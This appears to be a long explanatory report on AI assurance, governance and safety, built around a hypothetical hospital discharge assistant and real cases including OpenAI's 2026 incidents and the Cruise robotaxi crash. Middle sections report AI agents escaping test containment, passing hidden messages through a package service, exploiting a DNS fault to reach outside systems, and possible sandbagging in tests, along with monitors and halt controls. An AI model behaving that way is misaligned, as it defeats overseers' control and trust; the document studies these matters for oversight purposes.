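The hospital's case relies on 30,000 drafts without a serious error. To see why it needs so many, let *p* be the chance that a draft contains a serious error. If the tests are independent, so that the result of one does not affect the chance of an error in another, the chance of *n* clean drafts in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Now find the error rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

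(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If an assistant makes no errors in *n* tests, statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound on its error rate. An assistant with a higher error rate would pass all *n* tests less than 5% of the time. The bound is the highest error rate reasonably compatible with the result, and the true rate may be much lower. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the assistant's error rate is at or below 3/*n*, because that chance depends on how good similar assistants usually are.

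Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and describes how drug-safety specialists use it when a trial shows no cases of a particular side effect.

If the pharmacists test 10,000 drafts and find no serious errors, the upper bound is 3 in 10,000. Over a year, that would mean

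200,000 × 3/10,000 = 60

drafts with serious errors. Clinicians who catch 90% of them would miss 6, and the board allowed 2. Ten thousand clean drafts sounds like overwhelming evidence, but it cannot rule out three times the harm that the board was willing to accept.

To bring the bound down to one in 10,000, the pharmacists need

3/*n* = 1/10,000, so *n* = 30,000

clean drafts. If an expert took ten minutes to mark each one, this would take 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of one person's work.

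The 5% is a value judgement about how often to risk approving an assistant that is too dangerous, much like the limit of two errors. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* describes a formula that works for other levels of confidence. The hospital would need about 46,000 clean drafts for 99% confidence and about 16,000 for 80%.

A team also has to set the number of tests before it starts, because testing until the figures look good would give a bad assistant extra chances to pass. If one serious error turns up, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the hospital would need about 47,000 drafts with no other serious errors.

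The evidence about clinicians is also uncertain. They missed 20 of 300 planted errors, so the 95% upper bound on their miss rate is just under 10%. This narrowly supports the assumed catch rate of 90%. Because either bound could be wrong, the hospital can claim only 90% confidence, not 95%, that both hold.

### How the calculation can go wrong

When a study reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm. The pharmacists marking the test drafts could also miss errors. If they miss one serious error in ten, they need about 33,000 apparently clean drafts to reach the same bound.

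The tests also have to resemble the work. Suppose 300 of the 30,000 test cases are patients on dialysis, who need unusual doses of many drugs. For them alone, the upper bound is 3 in 300, or 1%. If the hospital discharges 2,000 dialysis patients a year, up to 20 of their drafts could contain a serious error. Those errors alone would equal the whole year's allowance, though they came from 1% of patients, and the overall result would still look fine. The hospital could find out by testing many more dialysis cases than their 1% share.

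Reworded versions of the same case add little evidence. A team might turn 3,000 real cases into 30,000 by writing ten versions of each. If the assistant handles all ten versions of a case the same way, the team has effectively run only 3,000 tests, and the upper bound is one in 1,000.

Results can also go out of date, because they apply to only one version of the model and its instructions. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose listing the conditions each conclusion depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and having the conclusion lapse automatically when an important condition changes. Auditors might re-examine a company's governance once or twice a year, review each new release or serious incident as it happens, and use software to monitor the system's behaviour continuously.

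Clinicians may also become less attentive. Rerunning the 30,000 drafts would not reveal this, but planted errors could.

The most awkward possibility is that the assistant detects tests and behaves more carefully in them than it would on the wards. More tests of the same kind would not help. The hospital could instead run the assistant silently on live cases while clinicians write their own lists, so that nothing distinguishes the trial from ordinary work. For frontier models, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors at AAL-2 investigate "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance in tests, with some access to the model's internals.

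### Four claims that people run together

A supplier with good results might say that it saw no failures, that the assistant passed its test, that failures will be rare in use, or that a failure cannot happen. Each claim needs something that the one before it does not, even though the four can sound like the same claim made with growing confidence.

"We saw no failures" is a statement about the past, and it could be true after 30,000 careful tests, after ten tests, or after 30,000 tests that nobody marked properly. The meaning of "it passed the test" depends on the pass mark. An assistant could pass a test that required 99% of drafts to be free of serious errors and still produce 300 drafts with serious errors out of 30,000.

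The claim the hospital needs, that failures will be rare in use, is a prediction. To support it, the supplier must state the failure rate that counts as rare, run enough tests to justify that figure, and explain why the test conditions resemble those on the wards.

No amount of testing can show that a failure is impossible, because tests without a failure lower the upper bound on the failure rate but never bring it to zero. *How to do it*, a paper on difficult thyroid operations, describes new senior surgeons who must warn patients about complications that have never occurred in their own operations. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a particular complication can say only that its true rate is probably below 3%.

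A proof can establish some narrow claims that tests cannot. The UK guide includes formal verification, which uses mathematical methods to establish that a system satisfies a specific requirement. The hospital's supplier might prove that its software never releases a list with a dose above the maximum in a stored table. That proof would be valuable, but it would not cover a missing drug, and the table could contain a mistake.

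### Accurate reports and unsafe systems

An assurer can do everything right and still fail to warn the hospital of the danger. Suppose the supplier's criteria count a draft as correct if it matches the patient's notes. The assurer tests 30,000 drafts and accurately reports that they all match. The report doesn't mention out-of-date doses in the notes, because nobody asked the assurer to check the notes themselves.

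ISAE 3000 requires criteria to be complete, which should prevent some of this. But whether criteria are complete depends on what the users have to decide. The supplier's programmers may need to know only whether the output matches the notes, while the board needs to know what happens to patients. When criteria are designed for a specific purpose, the standard requires the report to warn that the result may not suit another purpose. The board has to notice that warning and ask for the missing work.

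Brundage and colleagues would let auditors set criteria themselves, instead of only checking the measures a supplier has chosen. This would make it harder for suppliers to choose criteria that are easy to meet. But if every auditor set different criteria, buyers would struggle to compare suppliers, which is one reason the UK government wants common standards.

Conversely, a system can be safe without anyone being able to show it, and this happens often enough to plan for. The supplier may refuse to share its records, so the assurer has to decline to give a conclusion. A new system may not have been used enough yet to provide the evidence.

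Even a fair test can fail a good assistant. Suppose the assistant makes one serious error in 20,000 drafts, half the rate the hospital allows. It would still make at least one in 30,000 test drafts about 78% of the time, so it would usually fail the hospital's requirement to complete them all without a serious error. A test of 170,000 drafts that allowed up to ten errors would pass this assistant about three times in four, and would pass an assistant exactly at the limit only 5% of the time. However, collecting that many live cases would take the hospital about ten months of discharges.

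## How governance, management, safety and assurance depend on one another

The hospital's board cannot wait ten months for live cases before it decides anything. Suppose it meets when the pharmacists have marked 10,000 past drafts and found no serious errors. There could still be up to three times as many missed errors as the board allows, so the directors don't yet know whether the assistant is within their limit.

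They could close the gap in any of four ways. The pharmacists could mark another 20,000 drafts, which would take about 3,300 hours and would be enough only if they found no errors. The wards could use the assistant for a third of their lists, provided those patients resemble the ones in the tests. Managers could add a second check that catches two thirds of the errors clinicians miss. Or the board could accept six missed errors a year instead of two.

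More testing would improve the evidence without changing the risk to patients, whereas narrower use or a stronger check would reduce that risk. Raising the limit would change only how much risk the hospital tolerates, and it is tempting because it takes no effort. The board might have a good reason to raise it, such as a study showing that doctors make far more errors unaided, but the difficulty of proving that the assistant meets the old limit is not one.

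Whichever option the board picks, the same loop begins again. The board sets a limit, and managers run the measures meant to keep harm within it. The system in use is then safe to some degree. Assurers report on how safe it is, and the board decides again. Safety is the condition that everyone in the loop is trying to bring about or detect, rather than a job that any of them does.

### What passes at each handover

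| Handover | What should pass | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Board to managers | A limit, the authority to act and enough money | Managers choose their own limit, or work without one |
| Managers to the wards | Training, a checking procedure and a tested version of the model | The policy exists, but clinicians work as they did before |
| Wards to assurers | Records, access and honest answers | Assurers can judge only the paperwork |
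| Assurers to board | A conclusion, its scope and the doubts that remain | Directors hear "passed" and nothing else |

A handover between a board and its managers can fail even when both work hard. Suppose the board sets a limit of two "serious" errors but does not define "serious". The managers therefore choose to count only errors that put a patient back in hospital, and they report one. The board is reassured, although several other patients took the wrong dose for a month and stayed out of hospital only by luck.

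Doubts are easily lost as assurance findings are passed up to the board. The ward pharmacist's doubt about the planted errors, which were all overdoses, might take up a page of the assurer's report but only half a sentence of its summary. The board's dashboard could leave it out and show only a green circle, and the directors would then make their decision without knowing about it.

A board that meets every quarter may also receive an accurate report too late, after the wards have stopped using the version of the model it describes. The board can deal with this by making some decisions in advance. For example, it could rule that the chief medical officer must suspend the assistant, without waiting for a meeting, if clinicians miss more than 30 of the 300 planted errors in any quarter.

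### Four accounts of how the terms fit together

Writers on AI often treat one of these activities as part of another rather than arranging them in a loop. The UK government's guide to assurance describes assurance as "an important aspect of broader AI governance". In the guide's diagram, governance addresses the risks of AI, technical standards support governance, and assurance mechanisms measure compliance.

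This account is right about what assurance is for. A government that makes rules without checking on anyone cannot know whether the rules work, and a report that informs no decision is a waste of money. But people with no authority over a system also use assurance. An insurer might read the testing firm's report on the discharge assistant, and so might a foreign hospital that is thinking of buying the assistant.

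The same guide also lists "accountability and governance" among five principles that assurance helps organisations put into practice. So it treats assurance as part of governance, and governance as one of the things assurers check. Both are true, so a diagram that nests one inside the other cannot show the full relationship.

In *Auditing Large Language Models*, Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023) propose governance audits of the companies that develop language models, model audits before release, and application audits of the products built on the models. Assurance therefore covers governance too. For the discharge assistant, auditors would examine the organisation that developed the language model, then the model, then the assistant itself.

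An assurer can examine how an organisation makes decisions, such as whether anyone had the power to stop a release. But an auditor can only compare a board's conduct with stated criteria, and cannot certify that two missed errors a year is the right limit. Somebody also has to commission the audits and act on them, which is part of governance too. A governance audit of the developer would not cover the hospital's own board, although that board decides how the wards use the assistant.

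A third common approach treats safety as one goal among several. One of the UK's five principles covers safety, security and robustness, and the others cover transparency, fairness, accountability, and people's ability to contest a decision. The guide also lists privacy among the risks that governance should address. A safe system can still fail on these other goals. For example, an assistant that never got a dose wrong could still send patients' records to a company with no right to see them.

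The goals are difficult to separate because they overlap. If the assistant makes most of its errors on patients from one ethnic group, it is unfair to them because it is unsafe for them. If a hospital makes the pharmacy responsible for safety and an equality officer responsible for fairness, neither may compare error rates between groups. The UK's list also mixes outcomes with the means of achieving them. Fair treatment matters to patients for its own sake, while clear accountability matters mostly because it helps prevent or correct problems.

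Some people use "AI safety" as an umbrella term that includes governance, management and assurance. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades AI companies in six domains, which include governance and risk assessment as well as technical research. The institute's survey asked companies 16 questions about whistleblowing policies and six about external safety tests before release.

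There is a good case for looking at all of this when the harm could be catastrophic, because the public is in more danger if employees dare not report a concealed failure. But a better whistleblowing policy could presumably raise a company's grade without making its models any less dangerous. Readers can easily mistake the grade for a measure of how safe the products are, because the title contains the word "safety".

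The titles companies give their own documents are no more reliable. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that "safety policies" usually combine evaluation schedules, conditions for halting development, and arrangements for accountability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* mostly covers management, despite its title. It describes processes for assessing and reducing large-scale risks under Californian and EU law, and draws partly on ISO/IEC 42001.

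### Good governance, unsafe system

The hospital's limit allows two serious missed errors a year, and one of them could kill a patient. The family would be entitled to ask whether the limit was reasonable, but the death alone would not show that the board had been careless.

A real case from July 2026 is harder to judge. OpenAI already had a formal process for overseeing risk, set out in its *Preparedness Framework*. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

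Even so, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got round the controls meant to isolate them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the company had reduced the models' safeguards to test the full risk. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target it.

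A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes how the models used Artifactory, a service through which OpenAI brought in software packages. The models wrote files to it, which let agents that were supposed to be separate exchange messages, and they also reached the internet through it. OpenAI began to treat the matter as a security incident on 5 July, the day after the service became unstable and stopped.

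Whether OpenAI was well governed at the time is in dispute. *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that California's attorney general has since sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from test environments. The July incident therefore supports the modest conclusion that committees and a written framework do not contain a model if the barriers around it are flawed.

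### Safe systems that nobody can vouch for

The UK guide calls trust in a system "justified" when it rests on reliable evidence. Without such evidence, a careful hospital will not use an assistant even if it is safe. Patients then wait longer to go home, and no one will trace the delay to the missing evidence.

EconoTimes reports that OpenAI held back several models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Some of those models may already have been safe enough, but nobody could have known this at the time, so requiring evidence meant delaying them too. Such a delay is easier to defend when the possible harm is severe or permanent than when the product is a tool that suggests meeting times.

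### Good test results, unsafe system

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company trained to work on tasks for a long time. Its persistence helped it solve difficult, open-ended problems but also gave it more chances to do things nobody wanted. When OpenAI allowed limited use inside the company, staff saw new kinds of failure that existing evaluations had missed.

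OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new evaluations. The old evaluations may have measured what their designers intended, but on tasks too short for these problems to appear. OpenAI had restricted who could use the model, and somebody was watching it and could stop it. Both precautions limited the damage. An assurer who reports that a system is safe should therefore also explain how people would find out if that conclusion were wrong.

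### Findings without the power to act

Suppose the testing firm reports that clinicians fail to notice half of all omitted drugs. If the assistant still has no clear owner, the wards may keep using it as before, even if everyone agrees with the report.

In a company, the problem may be speed. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent was doing a training task that involved searching for information. It found a fault in the training environment's DNS, the service that matches internet names to addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job about two and a half hours after that.

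The previous month OpenAI had announced a rule for such cases. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company would immediately halt any flagged process if staff could not confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. In this incident the finding came quickly but the decision came slowly, so the rule either did not work or did not yet cover this job. If it did not yet cover the job, the incident is a good argument for extending it.

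OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, and added two independent layers to block the same route. So people at the company had the power to act, and used it to stop much more than one job. But in the first few hours they lacked a quick path from the alert to someone who would give the order.

### Leveson's control structure

Nancy Leveson's theory of accidents is a good reason to distrust sorting work into governance, management, safety and assurance. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Legislatures, regulators, company managers and operators form a hierarchy in which each level places limits on the one below and receives feedback from it. Accidents happen when a limit is missing, people do not enforce it, or the feedback is late or wrong.

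Each controller also acts on a mental model of what it controls, and this model can become inaccurate. The hospital's directors might believe that clinicians still spend three minutes on every list, as they did when the board approved the assistant. If clinicians now spend 40 seconds, the board will make decisions that would have been reasonable then but may not be now.

In this theory, the board helps make the discharge assistant safe, just as the clinician does. Governance, management and assurance are all part of the structure that produces safety. Separating them could do harm, because engineers might conclude that the board does not concern them, and directors that safety is a matter for engineers.

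Much of this is correct. A hazard analysis of the assistant should include the board's decisions, because cutting clinicians' hours could be as dangerous as a software fault.

The parts of a loop can work together and still be distinct. A heating system has a thermostat, a boiler and a thermometer, and the room is warm only if all of them work. When the room is cold, the engineer has to find out which one has failed, because replacing the thermometer will not fix a broken boiler. Leveson's theory depends on such distinctions. An investigator who follows it asks whether someone set the wrong limit, whether people failed to apply it, or whether the feedback was misleading. In the hospital, those would be failures of governance, management and assurance respectively.

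Zhao answers a similar objection about safety and security, which also affect each other constantly. Zhao points out that doctors need separate words for causes, symptoms and treatments, even though these are intertwined. People must be able to tell two things apart before they can study how they interact. Zhao cites a framework by Johnson and Kelly in which safety and security teams keep their own assurance work and exchange information at agreed points.

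The remaining disagreement is partly about words. Someone who uses "safety" for the whole control structure will need another word for whether patients come to harm. But the theory's practical warning still stands despite the reply. An organisation that separates these jobs has to put real effort into the handovers between them, because nobody will be responsible for the gaps by default.

### When a governing body commissions its own judge

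The hospital's board hires the testing firm, approves its questions, pays its fee and receives its report. This works reasonably well when the subject is the assistant, because the directors want to know whether it is safe. The arrangement is weaker when the directors may be at fault, because few boards would commission a report on their own conduct and fewer would publish it. The directors may, for example, have chosen a limit that nobody could check or ignored a warning about staffing.

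The problem is worse when the same company builds a system and decides whether to release it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm the company's safety claims or add to the evidence for them. The testers it describes are experts whom OpenAI invites, so the company can also stop inviting them.

In November 2026 OpenAI went further, announcing in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will send a team of six for four months. The team will assess whether OpenAI's training rewarded models for working covertly against their developers, whether models have tried this in tests or internal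 use, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

The terms give Apollo some protection. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for a conclusion, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. OpenAI can therefore keep some evidence out of the reports, but readers should be able to see that something is missing.

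Critics object mainly to the limits on access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. If an employee contacts Apollo without prior approval, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

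OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's pledge.

How much the restrictions matter depends on what the assessors are judging. A team with the right models, training data and monitoring records could reach a sound conclusion about whether monitors catch bad behaviour, even without access to Slack. But it could not find out whether managers had dismissed a warning, because that would require hearing from people the managers had not chosen. The programme looks better suited to assurance about models than about OpenAI's governance, which is consistent with its stated focus on alignment and safeguards.

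The four arrangements also differ in independence. METR will set its own priorities within a training run that OpenAI selected. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work. Goodfire's help may be very valuable, but it is closer to management than to third-party assurance.

No contract can fully remove the problem while the organisation being assessed controls the assessors' access. A hospital board could have the testing firm send its report to a health regulator and the directors at the same time, so that the board could not withhold it. An AI company could have its assessors report in the same way to a regulator with the power to demand whatever they were unable to see.

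### Who checks the assurers?

If the hospital needs a testing firm because it cannot take the supplier's word, it seems to need somebody to check the testing firm too. An accreditation body can do that, but then somebody has to check the accreditation body. For AI, the first of these checks are weak. *Mind the Gap* describes the accreditation criteria for third-party auditors as still evolving, and assurance for systems based on large language models as in its infancy.

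The chain of checkers can end because each can have a smaller job than the one before. The testing firm marks 30,000 drafts. The accreditor only has to establish that the firm's pharmacists are competent and its methods are sound, and might re-mark 200 of those drafts to see whether it agrees. A government department can oversee the accreditor without reading any drafts. The chain then ends with ministers whom voters can remove, as most public oversight does, although this falls far short of certainty.

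A second opinion can be worth more than another layer of approval. Suppose that a testing firm wrongly passes a dangerous assistant one time in 20, and that a second firm, working independently, does the same. Both would pass it only

1/20 × 1/20 = 1/400

of the time. If both firms use the same drafts, however, whatever is missing from the drafts will mislead them both, and the second approval will add very little. Two assurers with different data, methods and sources of money give much better protection than two who share them.

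The research organisations METR and Redwood Research each published an investigation of the July incident at OpenAI, according to 日本時事新聞. Readers can compare these with the company's own account. METR now relies on OpenAI for access as an embedded assessor, which is a reason to want other investigators who do not depend on it for access.

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* aims to create a thriving market in assurance, which the government expects to increase confidence in AI and help the economy grow. More firms would mean more second opinions, but a supplier that can choose between ten firms may choose the most lenient, so a market makes accreditation more important. What happens after approval also tests an assurer's judgement. If the firm approves the assistant and patients keep going home with the wrong pills, the firm's next client ought to hear about it,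 so somebody has to record and publish the errors.

### OpenAI's risk document, sorted

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company controls its most advanced models after the July incident. It divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outside users. The title suggests a document about management, and much of it is, but it contains all four kinds of thing:

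| What the document describes | Kind |
|---|---|
| A board committee oversees decisions at each stage, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disputes about disclosing incidents | Governance |
| A model and its safeguards must pass a review before the next stage | Governance, based on assurance |
| Monitors alert security staff, and employees can propose incidents for disclosure | Management |
| Sandboxes, virtual machines and network barriers contain models during research | Measures that serve safety |
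| Teams of models try to break out | Evaluation, which supplies evidence for assurance |

The reviews combine two distinct jobs, judging the evidence gathered about a model and deciding whether it may go ahead. Whether the reviews have any force depends on who makes that decision and whether that person ever refuses. The models that OpenAI held back are some evidence that a refusal is possible.

Each review also has to consider different evidence, because OpenAI relies on different safeguards at each stage. During research it relies mostly on containment and monitoring, since it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Employees then use the model outside containment, where it can reach the internet, the company's Slack and its source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI regards this as a large change in risk. Evidence that containment held during research would be little help at that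 point, because the reviewers need to know how the model behaves without it.

Safety cases are part of assurance, but a rule requiring them is part of governance. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. But OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The announcement is not a claim that OpenAI has already shown its training to be safe.

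In the containment tests, teams of OpenAI's strongest models try to get past the barriers or reach the internet. If they fail, the result applies to these models with the time and instructions they had, and is weaker evidence about the next model, which may be more capable. The testers also resemble the models the barriers are meant to contain, so they are well matched in ability but may overlook the same weaknesses. EconoTimes points out that OpenAI did not claim its environments were impossible to breach.

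Control Room, a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, is the hardest item to classify. It acts through the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to write a stop function. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay, which occurs because the infrastructure briefly stores the results of its permission checks. If Control Room fails, output from frontier research models also stops.

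The halt is a safety measure, but the 35 seconds begin only when somebody gives the order. In September OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job after a person started looking into the alert, and a faster switch would have saved almost none of that time. Governance determines who may give the order, and management determines how quickly an alert reaches that person. OpenAI has also run as many as 10,000 agents together on one mathematics problem, and only a test could show whether the halt would take 35 seconds with that many running.

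If OpenAI's monitors detect that a research model has reached the internet, the system now pauses the work without waiting for a person to act. Someone at the company had to decide beforehand that this was acceptable, even though a false alarm could interrupt an expensive training run.

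## What organisations get wrong when they treat the terms as one

Business leaders do not agree on what to call the processes that make AI work as intended. In 2024 the research firm DG Cities surveyed 1,347 leaders and managers in seven British industries for the UK government, and interviewed 30 business leaders. *AI Assurance Taxonomies* (Houghton and King, 2024) reports that 30% of respondents preferred "AI governance", 20% "AI quality assurance", 13% "AI risk management" and 10% "AI assurance", the government's own term.

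People seem to favour the words their organisation already uses. A banker called "AI assurance" "too woolly" and preferred "AI risk management", because managing risk was already a large part of the bank's work. Among large companies, 34% chose "AI governance", compared with 24% of small and medium-sized ones. Only half of the respondents thought "audit", "assessment" and "assurance" differed in meaning.

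The survey shows that the vocabulary is unsettled. If two companies both say they have "AI governance", one may mean a board committee and the other a set of tests. The survey does not show that this caused any harm, since a manager can use a loose word for a job and still do the job well. None of the four popular answers was simply wrong either, because the question was about making AI work as intended, which takes decisions, daily work and evidence.

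Later research suggests that how often companies mention governance is a poor guide to what they do. BSI, the British standards body, found in 2025 that governance and regulation came up 80% more often in the reports of UK companies than in those of Indian companies. Yet only 28% of the business leaders it surveyed knew what data their company used to train or run its AI tools, down from 35% earlier that year.

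Loose words start to matter when someone accepts one thing as proof of another.

### A certificate taken for a safe product

Suppose the supplier of the discharge assistant sends the hospital an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and a buyer therefore ticks the "AI safety" box on the hospital's purchasing form. Nobody has lied, but the certificate covers the supplier's management system, while the box is about the assistant. People who read the form later see the tick but not the certificate it was based on.

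Sales material can encourage this mistake. AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* says the certificate helps companies demonstrate that their agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough for real-world enterprise deployment". Certification includes tests of the product, so this claim is better supported than it would be on a management system certificate. But no general standard can include the hospital's limit of two missed errors a year.

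Buyers can also wrongly assume that a certificate for one product covers another. In August 2026, KPMG (2026) announced that it was the first of the Big Four accounting firms to get AIUC-1 certification. The certificate covers one platform, aIQ Capture, which went through more than 900 technical tests. A client who uses a different KPMG tool learns nothing about it from those tests.

Buyers can correct this mistake by writing down what the certificate covers next to what they need to know. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, advises them to find out who did an assessment, whether the assessors had the right expertise, which safeguards they examined and what they left out. Desai's firm sells such assessments, but the questions would be just as useful to a buyer who never hired it.

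### A policy taken for a working control

A board can easily inspect a policy because it comes with the meeting papers, but directors rarely see the controls, which consist of what people and machines do in practice, including at busy times. Directors may therefore read the policy and assume that the controls match it.

Surveys find a wide gap between having AI policies and having the controls to prove they are followed. Compare the Cloud's *Survey* reports that 55% of the 500 decision-makers questioned by Arctera, a software business, had AI policies, training and review steps, but only 19% had the controls to prove how staff had handled AI-assisted communications and decisions. HCAMag's *Few employers have fully implemented AI governance* reports that 25% of the more than 400 risk and audit professionals surveyed by AuditBoard had fully working AI governance programmes.

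The surveys agree less about how confident companies are. *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) describes a survey by Desai's firm, Schellman, in which 74% of 525 US professionals believed their organisation could pass an AI audit. Schellman put the share that was actually ready at 27%. But Grant Thornton's *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026) found that 78% of 950 business leaders lacked strong confidence that they could pass an independent audit within 90 days. The wording probably explains much of the difference, since someone can expect to pass without being strongly confident.

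All four firms sell something that would help close the gap they describe. The gap is also weak evidence of confusion, because a company may know that its new policy is not working yet.

A director can check whether a control is being used by asking for records of its use. At the hospital, these might be the last ten lists that the software blocked and the changes clinicians made to each. If nobody can produce them, the control may not be in use, which the board wouldn't learn from rereading the policy.

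### A passed test taken for permission to release

An organisation can sensibly refuse to release any product that fails a test. But if passing is enough for release, the organisation is treating its tests as a list of everything that could go wrong. The people who wrote the tests have then made the release decision, perhaps years earlier and without knowing anything about the new version.

Even 30,000 drafts without an error would be a poor reason to start using the assistant in a week when the wards had lost a third of their night staff.

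The hospital can avoid this by having a named person approve each release and record the reasons. The record should include what the tests did not cover and who had doubts, so that the approver has to consider both.

### An ethics committee taken for independent assurance

In a hypothetical case, the hospital's ethics committee spends two meetings on the assistant, discussing whether patients should know that software drafted their list and who should benefit from the time saved. It recommends going ahead, and the board's minutes describe the assistant as "independently reviewed".

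The committee has given useful advice about what the hospital should do, but it has not looked at any drafts. It knows the error rate only from a manager's slides, and the chief executive appoints its members. Even honest, thoughtful members could have no way to tell whether the supplier's figures are right.

An ethics committee is easily mistaken for an assurer because both stand outside the project and give an opinion at the end. The committee lacks an assurer's criteria, access and independence. It could acquire them, for example with a budget for its own tests and members whom managers cannot remove. Unless it does, the hospital also needs the testing firm. The hospital still needs the committee, because the testing firm has no special insight into whether patients should be able to refuse.

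### The Cruise robotaxi accident

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The driverless car hit her, ran over her and stopped, then set off again with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

In a filing to a Californian regulator, Cruise (2024) published two reports it had commissioned. The engineering consultancy Exponent examined the technical causes, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how Cruise dealt with the authorities. Together, the reports describe a technical failure, a remote assistance failure and a reporting failure.

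The car dragged the pedestrian because its software misidentified the type of collision. It detected an impact but placed the pedestrian at the side of the car instead of in front. After a frontal collision, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. After a side collision, it was designed to pull over into the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but because of a map error the software did not accept the position, and the car moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed.

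The car was trying to reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the term means only a stable stop, which need not be the least risky option. The name could easily mislead people, although nothing in the reports shows that it misled Cruise's designers.

Koopman and Exponent disagree about whether the car could have avoided hitting the pedestrian. Exponent says it might not have been able to, even if it had reacted when the other driver hit her. Koopman uses a calculation in Exponent's report to argue that braking as soon as she entered the car's lane would have been enough. Both accept that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

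Cruise also had people watching. Contractors at its remote assistance centre in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already moving, and they had no chance to decide what it did next. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that the dragging would not have happened if the car had waited for remote confirmation before moving. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to move promptly because stranded robotaxis had drawn heavy criticism for blocking traffic. If so, someone had weighed traffic jams against injuries, which is a decision for a governing body even when engineers make it in the course of their work.

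The contractors' knowledge then failed to reach the people who needed it. According to notes from an internal interview, one of them saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood of AV" (the autonomous vehicle) and heard bumps. But Cruise's incident team at first rated the accident as minor, because remote assistance had described it that way. At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer worked out from the data that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Cruise seems not to have interviewed the contractors until more than a week after the accident, and Quinn Emanuel could not question either of them to confirm the notes.

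Cruise had a playbook for serious incidents, but at least one employee said that staff "aborted" it because it was "too manually intensive". The playbook is a good example of a policy without a working control. Other organisations might do no better. ISACA, an association of IT auditors and risk professionals, found that only 42% of survey respondents were confident that their organisation could investigate and explain a serious AI incident.

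The reporting failure began later that morning, when more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. Cruise's staff planned to show officials a video and wait for questions. In several meetings, connection problems disrupted the video and nobody from Cruise raised the dragging. A paralegal who did not know about it drafted the first written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. A deputy general counsel approved the draft, although meeting notes from that morning record the same lawyer's view that the dragging was the "biggest issue". A second report, ten days after the accident, also left out the dragging.

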